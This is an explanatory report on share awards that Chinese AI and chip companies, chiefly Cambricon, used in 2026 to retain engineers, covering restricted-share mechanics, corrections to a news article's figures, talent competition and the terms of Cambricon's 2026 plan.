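# Share awards to retain engineers at Chinese AI and chip companies

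## What was reported in August 2026, and the terms needed to read it

A share award is pay that lets employees acquire their company's shares, usually below the market price and only after they have worked there for a further period. Employers use these awards to tie part of an employee's income to the share price and to make resigning expensive. In 2026 several Chinese AI and chip companies offered them to most of their staff, although in China they have a reputation as a perk for executives.

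On 22 August, the technology news site The Next Web published *China’s AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (2026), which described share awards at three companies and explained them as a defence against rivals who poach engineers. Cambricon (寒武纪) designs AI chips for cloud servers and smaller devices. According to the article, it had released about 600,000 shares to 124 "core staff", worth an average of 5.57 million yuan per person. It had also granted 5 million shares to 944 employees, or 85.3% of its workforce, under a plan running to 2028, and had tied an incentive plan to a revenue target of roughly $14.8 billion. AMEC, which makes the machines used in chip factories, had a plan for more than 97% of its staff. Zhongji InnoLight makes optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers in a data centre can exchange data over glass fibre. Its plan was far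 narrower, with 2.48 million shares for 99 people.

All three are A-share companies, meaning their shares trade in yuan on a mainland Chinese exchange. They must publish the terms of their share plans, so anyone can check the article's figures for Cambricon against the company's filings. Most of the figures match, but some need correcting, and readers need to know how this kind of award works to understand the corrections.

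### How a restricted share works

Cambricon's awards are Type II restricted shares. Despite the name, the employee holds no shares at first. Under 寒武纪's *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026), the summary of the company's 2026 plan, an employee who meets certain conditions may buy shares from the company in instalments at a fixed price. Until then, the employee has no shareholder's rights and cannot transfer the award, pledge it as security or use it to settle a debt.

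In an invented example, a chip company's shares trade at 100 yuan. In March 2027 the company grants an engineer 1,000 restricted shares at a grant price of 50 yuan, which is what she will pay for each share if she later receives them. She pays nothing that day. The plan sets a two-year waiting period and requires the company's 2028 revenue to reach 1 billion yuan and her own performance rating to be good. She stays, revenue reaches 1.1 billion yuan and her rating is good, so the award vests in March 2029. She may now pay 50,000 yuan for her 1,000 shares. If the market price has risen to 120 yuan, they are worth 120,000 yuan, and her gain before tax is 70,000 yuan. She can sell them that week or keep them.

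If she had resigned in February 2029, she would have received nothing. If the share price had dropped to 40 yuan, the award would have been underwater, meaning she would have had to pay 50 yuan for a share selling at 40, and it would have made sense to let the award lapse. Real plans split an award into tranches that vest in different years. Many also set two levels of company performance, a target at which the full tranche vests and a lower trigger at which part of it does.

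A cash bonus is a sum of money that the employer pays and the employee can spend at once. With a restricted share, the employee pays the employer, and the share's value depends on the stock market. Much of the cost falls on existing shareholders through dilution, which means that their percentage of the company shrinks when it issues new shares for staff. The company also charges the estimated value of the awards against its profit over the vesting period, as share-based payment expense, although it pays out no cash for them.

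A Type II restricted share is much closer to an ordinary share option, which also gives the holder a right to buy at a fixed price later. But an ordinary option's price is normally set at or near the market price on the day of the grant, so the holder profits only if the shares rise. The price of a Type II restricted share is set at a discount. Cambricon set a grant price of 750 yuan for its 2026 award, and its shares closed at 1,156 yuan on the day of the grant, according to 寒武纪's *关于向2026年限制性股票激励计划激励对象首次授予限制性股票的公告* (2026), the notice of that grant. The shares could therefore fall about 35% before the market price reached the grant price. For accounting purposes, the two instruments are nearly the same. China's finance ministry has companies measure Type II shares the way they measure options, so Cambricon values its restricted shares with the Black-Scholes model, the standard formula for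 pricing options.

Cambricon's employees must pay for their shares, although The Next Web described companies as "handing out" shares and "giving away equity". If every share in the August 2026 grant vests, the 944 employees will pay Cambricon a total of 3 billion yuan. Cambricon has undertaken not to lend them the money or guarantee their loans.

China also has Type I restricted shares. The employee pays for these and receives them at the outset but cannot sell them until the conditions are met, and she bears the risk of a falling price in the meantime. If the conditions are not met, the company has to buy the shares back and cancel them. The Securities Times (证券时报) reported in *科技公司股权激励“大爆发”的三重趋势*, its 18 August 2026 survey of the year's plans, that most listed technology companies prefer Type II, which spares the employee the early payment and the company the buyback. Regulators allow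 Type II shares only on two boards, according to *645家A股上市公司年内发布股权激励计划* (2026) by the business news service Yicai (第一财经). These are the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, where Cambricon is listed, and ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies.

### The Cambricon figures against the filings

The awards to the 124 people and to the 944 people come from two different plans, and Cambricon granted them nearly two years apart. In August 2026 the 124 were collecting the first instalment of an award made on 27 September 2024. 寒武纪's *关于向激励对象授予预留限制性股票的公告* (2024), the notice of that grant, lists 129 recipients, 1,043,083 shares and a price of 75.10 yuan. The board adjusted the price and the number of shares in the award after Cambricon's distribution to shareholders for 2025, which multiplied the company's share count by about 1.49. 寒武纪's *关于调整2023年限制性股票激励计划授予价格及授予数量的公告*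 (2026) gives the new price as 49.40 yuan and the new total as 1,554,188 shares.

寒武纪's *关于2023年限制性股票激励计划预留授予部分第一个归属期符合归属条件的公告* (2026) sets out what happened to those 129 people, whose case closely follows the invented example. The company needed revenue of 1.1 billion yuan in 2024 and reached 1.174 billion. Five recipients had left and lost their awards. Of the 124 who remained, 103 had ratings high enough for the full instalment, while 21 had a middling rating and received 80% of theirs. Together they became entitled to 597,639 shares, which The Next Web reported as "around 600,000". Six of them are directors, senior managers or core technical staff. The label "core staff" is looser than it sounds, because Cambricon describes the other 118 only as people the board considers it necessary to motivate.

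Cambricon could have released these shares at any time between 29 September 2025 and 24 September 2026, and it did so near the end of that window. But it decided to award them in 2024, so the release cannot count as a response to the hiring contest of summer 2026.

The average of 5.57 million yuan is the market value of the shares before the employees pay for them. It is no guide to what the 944 will receive, because the older group pays 49.40 yuan a share and the newer group pays 750, about fifteen times as much.

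The newer award is also smaller than the article reported. On 17 August 2026, Cambricon's board granted 4 million shares to the 944 employees. The company is reserving the other million for people it will name later, and any of these not granted within twelve months of the shareholders' vote will lapse. Some could lapse, as happened under the previous plan, in 2023, when Cambricon granted 1,043,083 of the 1.5 million reserved shares and let the other 456,917 go. The 4 million shares average 4,237 per employee, compared with almost 5,300 using The Next Web's figures.

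The 85.3% figure is correct if measured against headcount at the end of 2025. The plan summary from Cambricon (寒武纪) lists 945 recipients out of 1,107 employees at that date, or 85.37%, and one recipient resigned before the grant, which lowers the proportion to 85.28%. If headcount grew in the first half of 2026, the proportion in August was somewhat lower. The company had made a broad award before, when 706 people received shares in the first grant of its 2023 plan. A broad award can still be small, and the 4 million shares in this one come to 0.64% of the company.

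The revenue target is 100 billion yuan in total over the three years from 2026 to 2028. That equals about $14.8 billion at the exchange rate that Zheng (2026), in *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*, used that month. The Next Web gave no period for the target, so a reader could mistake it for one year's revenue. The target averages about 33 billion yuan a year, roughly five times Cambricon's 2025 revenue of 6.5 billion, whereas 100 billion in a single year would be more than fifteen times. The three-year target is still steep, and it applies only to the final tranche; the earlier ones have lower thresholds.

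Cambricon's revenue measurement period ends in 2028, but the last shares from the August grant vest between 36 and 48 months after the grant date, or between August 2029 and August 2030. The plan as a whole can last 54 months, into February 2031, to leave time for any reserved shares. An engineer who leaves in the spring of 2029 forfeits the last tranche, even if Cambricon has already met its revenue target. That tranche is 40% or 50% of the award, depending on the employee's group.

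According to the survey in 证券时报, AMEC's 2026 plan covers at most 3,061 people, or 97.33% of all employees.

### How common the plans are

By 14 August 2026, 449 A-share companies had disclosed a share incentive plan since the start of the year, 27.56% more than in the same period of 2025, which implies about 352 companies a year earlier. The count comes from Wind, a Chinese financial data provider, and the Securities Times carried it from a survey by Sun Yan of the 21st Century Business Herald. Wind counts companies that have announced any kind of plan, including options. The count does not measure how many employees the plans cover or whether anyone receives shares.

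Earlier figures from the same data suggest that the growth came from more companies taking part, rather than from the same companies announcing more plans. By 7 July, 349 companies had disclosed plans, 29.93% more than a year earlier, while the number of plans had risen by only 18.71%, to 387, according to 东方财富网's *今年以来近350家A股公司披露股权激励计划* (2026), a Securities Daily article that the financial portal Eastmoney reposted. By 23 October, the total had reached 645 companies, well above the figure for the whole of 2025, as 第一财经 reported from Wind's data. About half of the plans used Type II restricted shares and about three in ten used Type I.

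According to Sun, about 73.6% of listed technology companies had such plans at the end of 2025, compared with 58.8% of all A-share companies. The article gives no source for either percentage and doesn't say whether they include companies whose plans have already expired, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.

Competition for AI engineers does not explain the whole increase. Makers of communications and other electronic equipment led the August count with 90 companies, followed by software and IT services with 37 and specialised machinery with 33. These three industries, which include many firms that do not work on AI, account for 160 of the 449, a little over a third. By October, reporters also noted a marked rise in plans at traditional manufacturers, which appeared just as anxious to keep their key people.

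## Why Chinese firms are competing for the same engineers

Employers are competing for the small group of engineers who have already designed a working AI chip or helped to train a large model. Few companies do this work, so few people have had the chance to learn it. Far more people in China want to work in AI, and their number is growing faster than the number of jobs. *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%* (Lv, 2025) reports, from the recruitment site Zhaopin's data, that the number of people seeking AI jobs rose 39% in the first three quarters of 2025, while openings rose only 3%.

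### Skills that take years to learn

A chip engineer needs three to five years of project work to mature, Wang Pan, co-founder of the chip company 速显微电子, told Yicai (第一财经) in *芯片人才市场“两头难”* (2026). Employers particularly value experience of tape-out, when a factory makes a trial batch of a finished design and the designers find out whether it works. Tape-out on a fairly modern process would cost a student more than 300,000 yuan, so most graduates have only run simulations. Employers sought three to ten years' experience for about 62% of chip vacancies in the first nine months of 2026, according to the recruitment site Liepin.

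AI chips require rarer skills. Designers can build a large processor from chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon joined in one package. This improves performance without shrinking the circuits further, which has become difficult and expensive. New vacancies for chiplet work more than tripled in those nine months, and offered an average of 649,500 yuan a year, compared with 291,900 for the chip industry as a whole. Enflame (燧原科技), which designs AI chips, advertised up to 1.8 million yuan for an architect with at least ten years' experience. An unnamed insider at a listed AI chip company told 第一财经 that only 200 to 300 people in China had that much experience and had also worked on a large AI chiplet project, and that leading firms already employed most of them.

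The scarce knowledge in model training is what researchers call the recipe, which covers how large to make the model, how to mix the training data, which training route to take, and many smaller tricks. Researchers work it out by trial and error on thousands of processors. A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, sometimes more than 100 million, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article from the business news group 36Kr. A company that hires someone who knows which experiments failed can avoid paying to repeat them.

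A headhunter named York told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A ByteDance HR employee recalled that the company's 2024 target list had a few hundred names. These are impressions from people in the trade, but they are plausible because there are so few employers. Allen, a partner at the recruitment firm 博思人才, estimated in Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) that only about a dozen companies in China could invest steadily in pre-training.

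AI infrastructure engineers build the systems that keep thousands of processors working together on one model. Their value depends on how much hardware they look after. An AI start-up founder, under the pseudonym Wang Hao, put Alibaba's investment in processors at close to $10 billion in 聯合新聞網's *清北AI博士年薪衝數百萬人民幣 陸業界：是這時代最值錢的人*. A new PhD who helps the company use them more efficiently is therefore cheap at several million yuan a year. On that figure, a 1% improvement in efficiency would be worth about $100 million of hardware.

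### How large the shortage is

In June 2026 Wei Shaojun, vice-chair of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that the supply of low- and mid-level staff broadly met demand but that high-end staff were lacking, according to 每经网's *八成以上集成电路设计企业为小微企业* (2026). He also said that China had about 3,900 chip design companies and that 87% of them employed fewer than 100 people. With so many small firms, the industry's experienced designers are likely to be spread thinly. An older estimate, that China is short of 300,000 chip workers, still circulates. A Shanghai training alliance cited it in May 2024 from an industry white paper.

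Graduates, meanwhile, find it harder to get hired. A recent microelectronics PhD graduate told 第一财经 that four years earlier, a relevant degree from a well-known university had been enough to get a job offer. Employers now choose from hundreds or thousands of CVs and also want relevant internships.

People in the industry expect the shortage of AI staff to last at least three more years, according to 최's *"보수 상한철폐" 中 빅테크, AI 인재 확보 사활*. Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University, told reporters that it would ease within five years as universities produce more graduates, model companies train their own people and demand perhaps stops growing.

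A company that is short only of senior engineers could give shares to them alone. One possible reason that some share plans cover 85% or 97% of the workforce is that engineers take years to develop. Someone who joins Cambricon from university in 2026 will have become attractive to rivals by about 2030, when the last shares from the August grant vest.

### How export controls add to demand

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years. It recently allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processor there, but US officials have described the number shipped since as trivial, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. Beijing has also ordered Chinese technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia. Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June 2026 said that 30% of their AI processor spending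 went to local chips, and they expected the share to reach 46% over the next twelve months.

ByteDance, TikTok's owner and Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, is part of this shift. Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company was giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget, partly to reduce geopolitical risk. In December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, a manager at its AI lab, Seed, said that ByteDance would train larger models on domestic chips (聯合新聞網, *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*). New US rules had just led banks to reassess a $1.2 billion loan for ByteDance's largest planned data centre outside China.

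Chipmakers' sales reflect the change, although the controls are only one cause. An expert in Global Times' *Chinese chip firms release strong profit forecasts for 2025* (2026) credited the industry's growth to demand, government support and the market space opened up by US restrictions. Wei forecast in November that domestic chip sales would rise 89% in 2026 to more than 1.5 trillion yuan, according to IT之家's *魏少军教授预测：2026 年国内芯片销售额将突破 1.5 万亿元* (2026). That total includes chips other than AI chips.

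Higher sales don't always create more design jobs, because a company can sell the same design many times. But individual Chinese AI chips remain years behind Nvidia's in performance, and local firms need experienced people to close the gap. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, which gives designers there another reason to improve performance through chiplets and packaging. New vacancies across the whole chip industry rose 22.2% in the first nine months of 2026.

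Export controls also raise the value of model engineers, because a company that cannot buy all the processors it wants has to get more out of those it has. According to the Greek news site ot.gr, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were competing especially hard for specialists in infrastructure and data, who can make models more efficient when computing power is limited.

### Moves between AI companies

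The best-documented losses are at Seed, the ByteDance team that develops the Doubao model. Nearly 70 technical specialists reportedly left within about a year, a count that Tech星球 credits to an earlier report by the business news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻). Tech星球 adds that nearly 30 of them joined a large Chinese company, which it does not name. KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff*, from April 2026, identifies that company as Tencent.

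經濟通's *【ＡＩ】字節跳動據報向Seed團隊提供特殊股票，以防止競爭對手挖角* (2026) gives the same numbers below its summary of a Financial Times story, in which unnamed sources said that ByteDance was offering Seed staff special options to stop rivals from hiring them. All these accounts probably rely on one count. They do not give the size of Seed, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 70 departures. Allen thinks ByteDance's staff losses look worse than they are because it employs so many AI staff.

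Xiao Xuefeng, who ran Seed's visual AI platform, Feng Jiashi, who had led its basic research on vision, and the infrastructure specialist Zhang Chi all went to Tencent. Tencent had acknowledged in late 2025 that it was behind its rivals in large language models. Yao Shunyu, whom it had hired from OpenAI, led the recruitment drive. According to TechNode (2026), the new staff arrived while Tencent was preparing the next version of its Hunyuan model.

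An anonymous insider at one large model developer told 智能涌现 that it was recruiting from ByteDance's data operation post by post and doubling people's pay. An anonymous source at another large company described a list of the ten most important people at a competitor. The company tried to recruit each of them. If they refused, it encouraged them to start their own businesses and offered to find investors, since the competitor would lose them either way.

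ByteDance has recruited in the same way. In 2024 it hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba, and 智能涌现 credits him with rapidly advancing the company's models that handle images and video. In 2026 it hired Guo Daya, a main author of DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek also lost Wang Bingxuan to Tencent and Luo Fuli to the phone and car maker Xiaomi, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that team stability is perhaps the company's biggest risk.

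Yet Allen regards DeepSeek as one of the more stable teams. Both views can be right, because few researchers left, but those who did had led important parts of the work. 万 counted ten researchers marked as departed among the nearly 300 authors listed in DeepSeek's V4 report, which is between 3% and 4%.

Tech星球 counted more than 100 moves in senior AI posts at large technology companies and leading start-ups over the past year, and called its tally incomplete. Not all the moves were to direct rivals. Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, founded a company, and Wu Tian left Baidu for the machinery maker Sany.

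### What rivals offer in cash

According to Lv, ByteDance increased its total spending on pay rises by 150% and its bonus pool, which includes some share options, by 35%. In a hypothetical company that had budgeted 4% of payroll for raises, a 150% increase would bring the budget to 10%, and the average raise would be about 10%. The Next Web reported that ByteDance and Tencent had offered pay increases of up to 150% and bonuses of around 35%. The same percentages appear in an internal ByteDance email of December 2025, where they refer to company budgets.

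OODA Loop's *Chinese firms Bytedance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150% pay increases* shows the source of the confusion. Its headline describes pay increases at both companies, but its text, based on a South China Morning Post report, refers to ByteDance's budgets. Tencent reportedly offered senior staff at competitors up to double their current salary.

Allen, a recruiter, told Tech星球 that if one employer would not offer a core DeepSeek researcher a package of 20 million yuan, another would. He also said that many core staff at Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, reached about 10 million yuan, including options, within three to five years of graduating. The 20 million presumably includes options too. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) presented his estimate as the going rate, below which offers to senior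 DeepSeek researchers were no longer competitive. Recruiters see real offers, but they often earn a percentage of the salary they negotiate, so they have reason to overstate pay.

Allen dates the jump in pay to late 2025, when a large company he did not name began offering core staff at leading model developers three times their existing pay. One start-up responded by raising its core staff's pay to around 10 million yuan.

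Far larger sums have also been reported. UBTech, which makes humanoid robots, offered up to 124 million yuan a year for a chief scientist, according to 최. Guo Daya's reported pay for moving to ByteDance was 100 million yuan a year, a figure that came from unnamed sources of the Chinese outlet LatePost and depended on the value of his options, according to Wang's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (2026). Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin group, denied the report and said the company had recently hired nobody for close to that amount. But he added that some Seed staff might make several hundred million yuan over four years if the business did very well, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】抖音否認前DeepSeek研究員以年薪近億元加入字節* (2026). Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how to value options that have not yet paid out.

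According to a headhunter in 智能涌现, perhaps only 10 to 20 people at each large company earn more than 10 million yuan, while ordinary researchers who work on its models earn 2 to 3 million.

Changing jobs raises pay far less in chip design than in AI model development. The insider at the listed AI chip company told 第一财经 that even top people now gained only 10% to 20% by moving, and that raising pay to win staff was bringing diminishing returns. The stories of doubled and tripled salaries concern model developers, so they are weak evidence of the pay competition Cambricon or AMEC faces.

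### The pull of foreign employers

The Next Web described the pressure on Chinese firms as "domestic as much as geopolitical". The reported moves out of Seed are evidence of the domestic pressure, since Tencent alone hired about 30 of the 70. But some of the others went to international technology companies. Qiao Siyuan left Seed for Meta in 2025, and Jiang Lu left ByteDance for Apple, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Both had worked at Google before joining ByteDance, so they had careers in the United States to return to.

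National figures make the pull from abroad look larger. China lost a net 1,729 AI researchers in 2025 and the United States gained a net 2,145, according to Carnegie China research cited in 世界新聞網's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*. China's loss is many times the number of documented moves between Chinese labs, but the comparison is loose because Carnegie's figure covers researchers across the whole country, while the reports of poaching cover senior people at a few companies. Carnegie's figure also doesn't show how many chip engineers went abroad.

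Chinese companies are also recruiting from American ones, with mixed results. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, and ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind to run Seed, its AI research team. A person familiar with Seed said that it tries to offer 50% more than OpenAI or Anthropic when a candidate has offers from them. Many candidates still prefer to stay in the United States, for the work-life balance and the chance to work on the most advanced models. The gap in ordinary pay is also wide. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer listed in Hong Kong, spent an average of about $203,000 per employee in 2025, while OpenAI advertises base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000 before any shares. Semafor reported that Beijing has restricted foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek to protect its technology. These limits could make it harder for the two companies to keep engineers.

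For the chip companies, domestic and geopolitical pressures are hard to separate, because export controls raise demand for Chinese chips and Chinese companies then compete with one another for the people who can design them.

### Why companies paid in shares in 2026

Shares were an unusually attractive way to pay engineers in the first half of 2026. The Star50, an index of large companies on the STAR Market, rose about 75% between April and June, according to The Business Times' *Chinese stocks turn biggest losers as global AI trade stumbles*. At its peak on 30 June, the index was valued at more than 80 times the profits investors expected its companies to earn over the following year.

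A high share price lets a company offer awards of the same value with fewer shares. Leaving aside what the employee pays, an award worth 1 million yuan takes 10,000 shares at 100 yuan each, but about 5,700 after the price rises 75%. Existing shareholders give up a smaller percentage of the company, and the company keeps its cash for research and equipment.

New listings gave more companies publicly traded shares to offer engineers. Shares in an unlisted company have no public price and are hard to sell, so an engineer may value them much less than salary. By mid-October, companies had raised $37 billion in mainland listings in 2026, already the highest annual total in three years, and technology firms accounted for more than a third. Shares in the memory chipmaker CXMT closed up 466% on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July (Dina, 2026, *CXMT founder pledges $5.6bn of his shares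 to staff*). A rise like that also gives engineers at other companies a reason to ask what their own employer's shares might be worth.

The rally alone cannot explain the plans. About 350 A-share companies had announced share plans by the same point in 2025, and Cambricon made its previous broad award under a plan from 2023. The rally better explains why the number of plans grew in 2026 than why companies use shares at all.

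Paying in shares also means that rivals can use a fall in the share price to recruit engineers. An engineer at one leading model start-up told 智能涌现 that a headhunter kept pointing out that his company's shares had fallen and asking whether he should look elsewhere. Cambricon's board made its August grant seven weeks after the Star50 index peaked, and by mid-October the index was nearly 40% below its level at the end of June.

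## How Cambricon's 2026 share plan works

Cambricon announced its 2026 plan after its shares had fallen about 30% from their peak. They closed at 1,128 yuan on 28 July, down from the 1,620 yuan that Zheng recorded for 30 June. The plan offers staff up to 5 million shares at 750 yuan each. Employees can buy their shares only if they stay at the company, their performance ratings are good enough and Cambricon's revenue grows very fast.

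### Approval in twenty days

The board's pay committee drafted the plan, and the full board met to consider it on 28 July 2026, after giving notice the same day. Three of the nine directors, Wang Zai, Liu Shaoli and Ye Haoyin, were to receive shares and did not vote. The other six voted in favour, according to Cambricon's board resolution.

Cambricon posted the recipients' names and job titles inside the company from 29 July to 7 August so that colleagues could object. The notice stayed up for ten days, the minimum required, and the pay committee received no objections. The company also had to check whether anyone who knew about the plan in advance had traded its shares in the previous six months.

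Shareholders voted on the plan on 17 August, in Beijing and online. It needed two thirds of the votes held by those taking part. Under Cambricon's meeting notice, shareholders due to receive awards, and shareholders connected with them, could not vote on it. The company had to count and publish small investors' votes separately, but those investors had no veto.

The most important shareholder was Chen Tianshi, Cambricon's chairman and general manager, who owned 28.32% of the company at the end of September, according to IT之家's *寒武纪 2026 年第三季度归母净利润 14.04 亿元，同比增长 147.74%* (2026). That is enough to block a two-thirds resolution unless turnout exceeds about 85%. Chen receives nothing under the plan, which excludes from its first grant anyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and the awards slightly reduce his percentage of the company.

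The board met again on the day of the shareholders' vote and granted 4 million shares to 944 people, according to the grant notice from 寒武纪. It had removed one person who had resigned and divided that person's allocation among the other recipients. The board had up to 60 days to make the grant. If it had missed that deadline, the plan would have ended, and the board could not have considered a new one for three months.

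Under the full plan from 寒武纪 (Cambricon), the pay committee drafts the terms and then gives an opinion on whether they clearly harm shareholders, so it judges its own work. Cambricon's law firm, Zhong Lun, also reviewed the grant, but it examined whether the company had followed the rules and left shareholders to decide whether the terms were a good bargain.

### What the rules allow

The main rules for share plans are the China Securities Regulatory Commission's Measures for the Administration of Equity Incentives of Listed Companies, issued in 2016 and amended in 2018 and 2025. The 2025 version is in force, according to Chambers' *Employee Incentives 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose China chapter comes from the Lantai law firm. Lantai expected stricter enforcement but little new legislation over the following year. STAR Market companies also follow the Shanghai exchange's listing rules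 and guidance.

A plan for most of the workforce is lawful because the rules define recipients broadly. The 2018 text of the Measures covers directors (except independent directors), senior managers and core technical or business staff. It also covers any other employee who directly affects the company's results and whom the company thinks it should motivate. Lantai says that broad plans are uncommon and that companies mostly give shares to managers and key specialists.

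Cambricon's share plans in force may together cover at most 20% of its shares, and no individual may receive more than 1%. The overall limit is lower on the main boards. 兆新股份's *2025年限制性股票与股票期权激励计划（草案）* (2025), from a company on Shenzhen's main board, gives limits of 10% overall and 1% per person.

Cambricon is below both limits. One per cent of the company is about 6.3 million shares, more than the whole 2026 plan. Cambricon's (寒武纪) plan summary puts the new plan at 0.80% of the company and the older awards, made under the 2023 plan, at 1.20%. The second figure is too low because it divides the number of older awards before a 2026 share issue by the number of company shares after it. In that issue, Cambricon gave shareholders 4.9 new shares for every 10 they held, which raised the total from 421.7 million to 628.3 million, according to its meeting papers. On a consistent count, the older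 awards come to about 1.8% and the two plans together to about 2.6%, still far below the 20% limit.

The usual benchmark for the grant price is half the recent average market price. Cambricon calculated this benchmark over four periods before the announcement and committed to a grant price no lower than the highest of the four results.

| Trading days before the announcement | Average price (yuan) | Half of the average (yuan) | 750 yuan as a percentage of the average |
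|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150.69 | 575.34 | 65% |
| 20 | 1,346.09 | 673.04 | 56% |
| 60 | 1,324.83 | 662.41 | 57% |
| 120 | 1,076.97 | 538.48 | 70% |

The 20-day average is the highest because it includes early July, just after the peak. The 120-day average also includes the spring, when the shares were much cheaper. Cambricon could have set the grant price at 673.04 yuan but chose 750 yuan, about 11% more. If all 4 million shares vest, the difference will cost employees about 308 million yuan. The company said it considered both how well the plan would work and its accounting expense, which a higher grant price reduces.

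The reserved shares have the same price, whatever the market price is when the board grants them, so an engineer who joins in 2027 could receive an award with a much smaller discount than her colleagues had, or no discount at all.

Once shareholders have approved a plan, Cambricon cannot bring vesting forward or cut the grant price to help employees after a fall in the market, even with another shareholder vote. A cash dividend of V yuan a share does lower the grant price, from P to P − V. If the company gives shareholders n free shares for each one they hold, the price becomes P ÷ (1 + n) and the number of shares in the award is multiplied by 1 + n, so that employees neither gain nor lose from the change in the share count.

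The 2023 plan's price fell from 75.10 to 49.40 yuan in this way. For 2025, Cambricon proposed a dividend of 1.5 yuan and 0.49 free shares per share, according to 寒武纪's *2025年年度报告* (2026), and (75.10 − 1.5) ÷ 1.49 = 49.40. Selling new shares to outside investors doesn't change the award price or the number of shares awarded.

Every unvested share in the plan is cancelled if, for example, an auditor gives an adverse opinion on Cambricon's latest accounts or financial controls, or if the company has failed in the past 36 months to pay out profits as it had promised. A recipient loses her own unvested shares if, for example, regulators have penalised her for a serious breach in the past twelve months. If false statements in Cambricon's filings made an award possible, recipients must return everything they gained from it.

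According to Chambers, employees can postpone the income tax on their awards for up to 36 months after vesting, but must pay it when they leave the company. The delay helps employees who have just spent a large sum on the shares and do not want to sell them right away.

According to Lantai's guide to the rules, independent directors must collect proxy votes from small shareholders, but Cambricon's meeting notice marks proxy collection as not applicable. The guide may be describing an older requirement, since Zhong Lun found the approvals lawful.

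### Who receives the shares

Six deputy general managers receive 60,000 shares each, for a total of 360,000, or 9% of the August grant. They are Chen Shuai, Liu Shaoli, Liu Yi, Wang Zai, Ye Haoyin and Zhang Yao. The plan allocated the other 3.64 million shares to 939 people, a number that fell to 938 after one resigned.

Those 938 people have about 3,880 shares each on average, roughly a fifteenth of an executive's allocation. Cambricon's plan lists only their combined total, so a few senior engineers may have much more than the average and many junior staff much less.

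Recipients must buy the shares with their own money. An executive needs 45 million yuan to buy all 60,000 shares, and an employee with an average award needs about 2.9 million. The payments fall due in two or three stages. Cambricon has ruled out loans and guarantees, so anyone who cannot raise the money in advance will have to borrow elsewhere or take fewer shares.

The plan summary from 寒武纪 puts coverage at 85.37% of the workforce, but that uses headcount from the end of 2025, and the current proportion is smaller. At the end of June 2026, Cambricon had 1,007 research and development staff, who made up 80.62% of all employees, according to 聯合新聞網's *寒武紀上半年賺人民幣逾21億元 營收增幅逐季放緩* (2026). That implies a workforce of about 1,249, so the 944 people in the August grant were about 75.6% of employees. Many of the around 300 people left out had probably joined during the year.

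The board can offer the million reserved shares to these people and to engineers it has yet to hire. It must choose the recipients by August 2027. The reserved shares may also go to foreign nationals, whom the August grant excludes. The Measures permit awards to foreigners in senior or core technical jobs, so the exclusion appears to be Cambricon's own choice.

### When the shares vest

Cambricon divides the recipients by whether they took part in its 2023 plan. In the table below, "newcomers" are those who did not, although some may have worked at the company for years. The senior group consists of the six executives and two other people, who are unnamed in the plan.

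| Group | People in the plan as announced | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 245 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Earlier participants | 692 | none | 50% | 50% |
| Senior group | 8 | none | 50% | 50% |

The person who resigned was a newcomer, so the newcomer group now has 244 people. Half of the reserved shares vest 18 months after the board grants them, and the other half vest after 30 months.

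Cambricon does not explain why newcomers start a year earlier, but the older awards may be the reason. Earlier participants may still have shares to collect at 49.40 yuan under the 2023 plan, which gives them a strong reason to stay through 2027. Newcomers have no such award, so a first instalment after one year gives them an incentive to stay.

The months in the table are the earliest dates on which Cambricon can release the shares. Each one opens a window of about a year, so the newcomers' first instalment could arrive at any time between August 2027 and August 2028. Under the 2023 plan, the company released one instalment near the end of its window.

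Most employees can sell their shares as soon as they receive them. Directors and senior managers can sell no more than 25% of their Cambricon shares in a year, and none for six months after leaving. These limits make it riskier for them to borrow money to buy shares. An executive who borrows 22.5 million yuan for her first 30,000 shares may be unable to sell enough of them to repay the loan quickly.

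### How performance decides the number of shares

Each instalment depends on Cambricon's total revenue since the start of 2026. If revenue reaches the target, the company factor is 100%. If it reaches only the trigger, which is 80% of the target, the factor is 80%. If revenue is below the trigger, the factor is zero and that instalment lapses for everyone.

| Period | Target (billion yuan) | Trigger (billion yuan) | Instalments that depend on it |
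|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13.5 | 10.8 | Newcomers' first |
| 2026–27 | 40.5 | 32.4 | Newcomers' second; everyone else's first |
| 2026–28 | 100 | 80 | Everyone's last |

The percentage of each instalment that employees receive rises in steps. They would receive 80% of the last instalment whether three-year revenue was 81 billion or 99 billion yuan, but none of it at 79 billion. Because the revenue totals are cumulative, a strong year makes the next target easier to reach, and Cambricon can still make up the shortfall from a weak year. But a later recovery does not restore an instalment that has lapsed.

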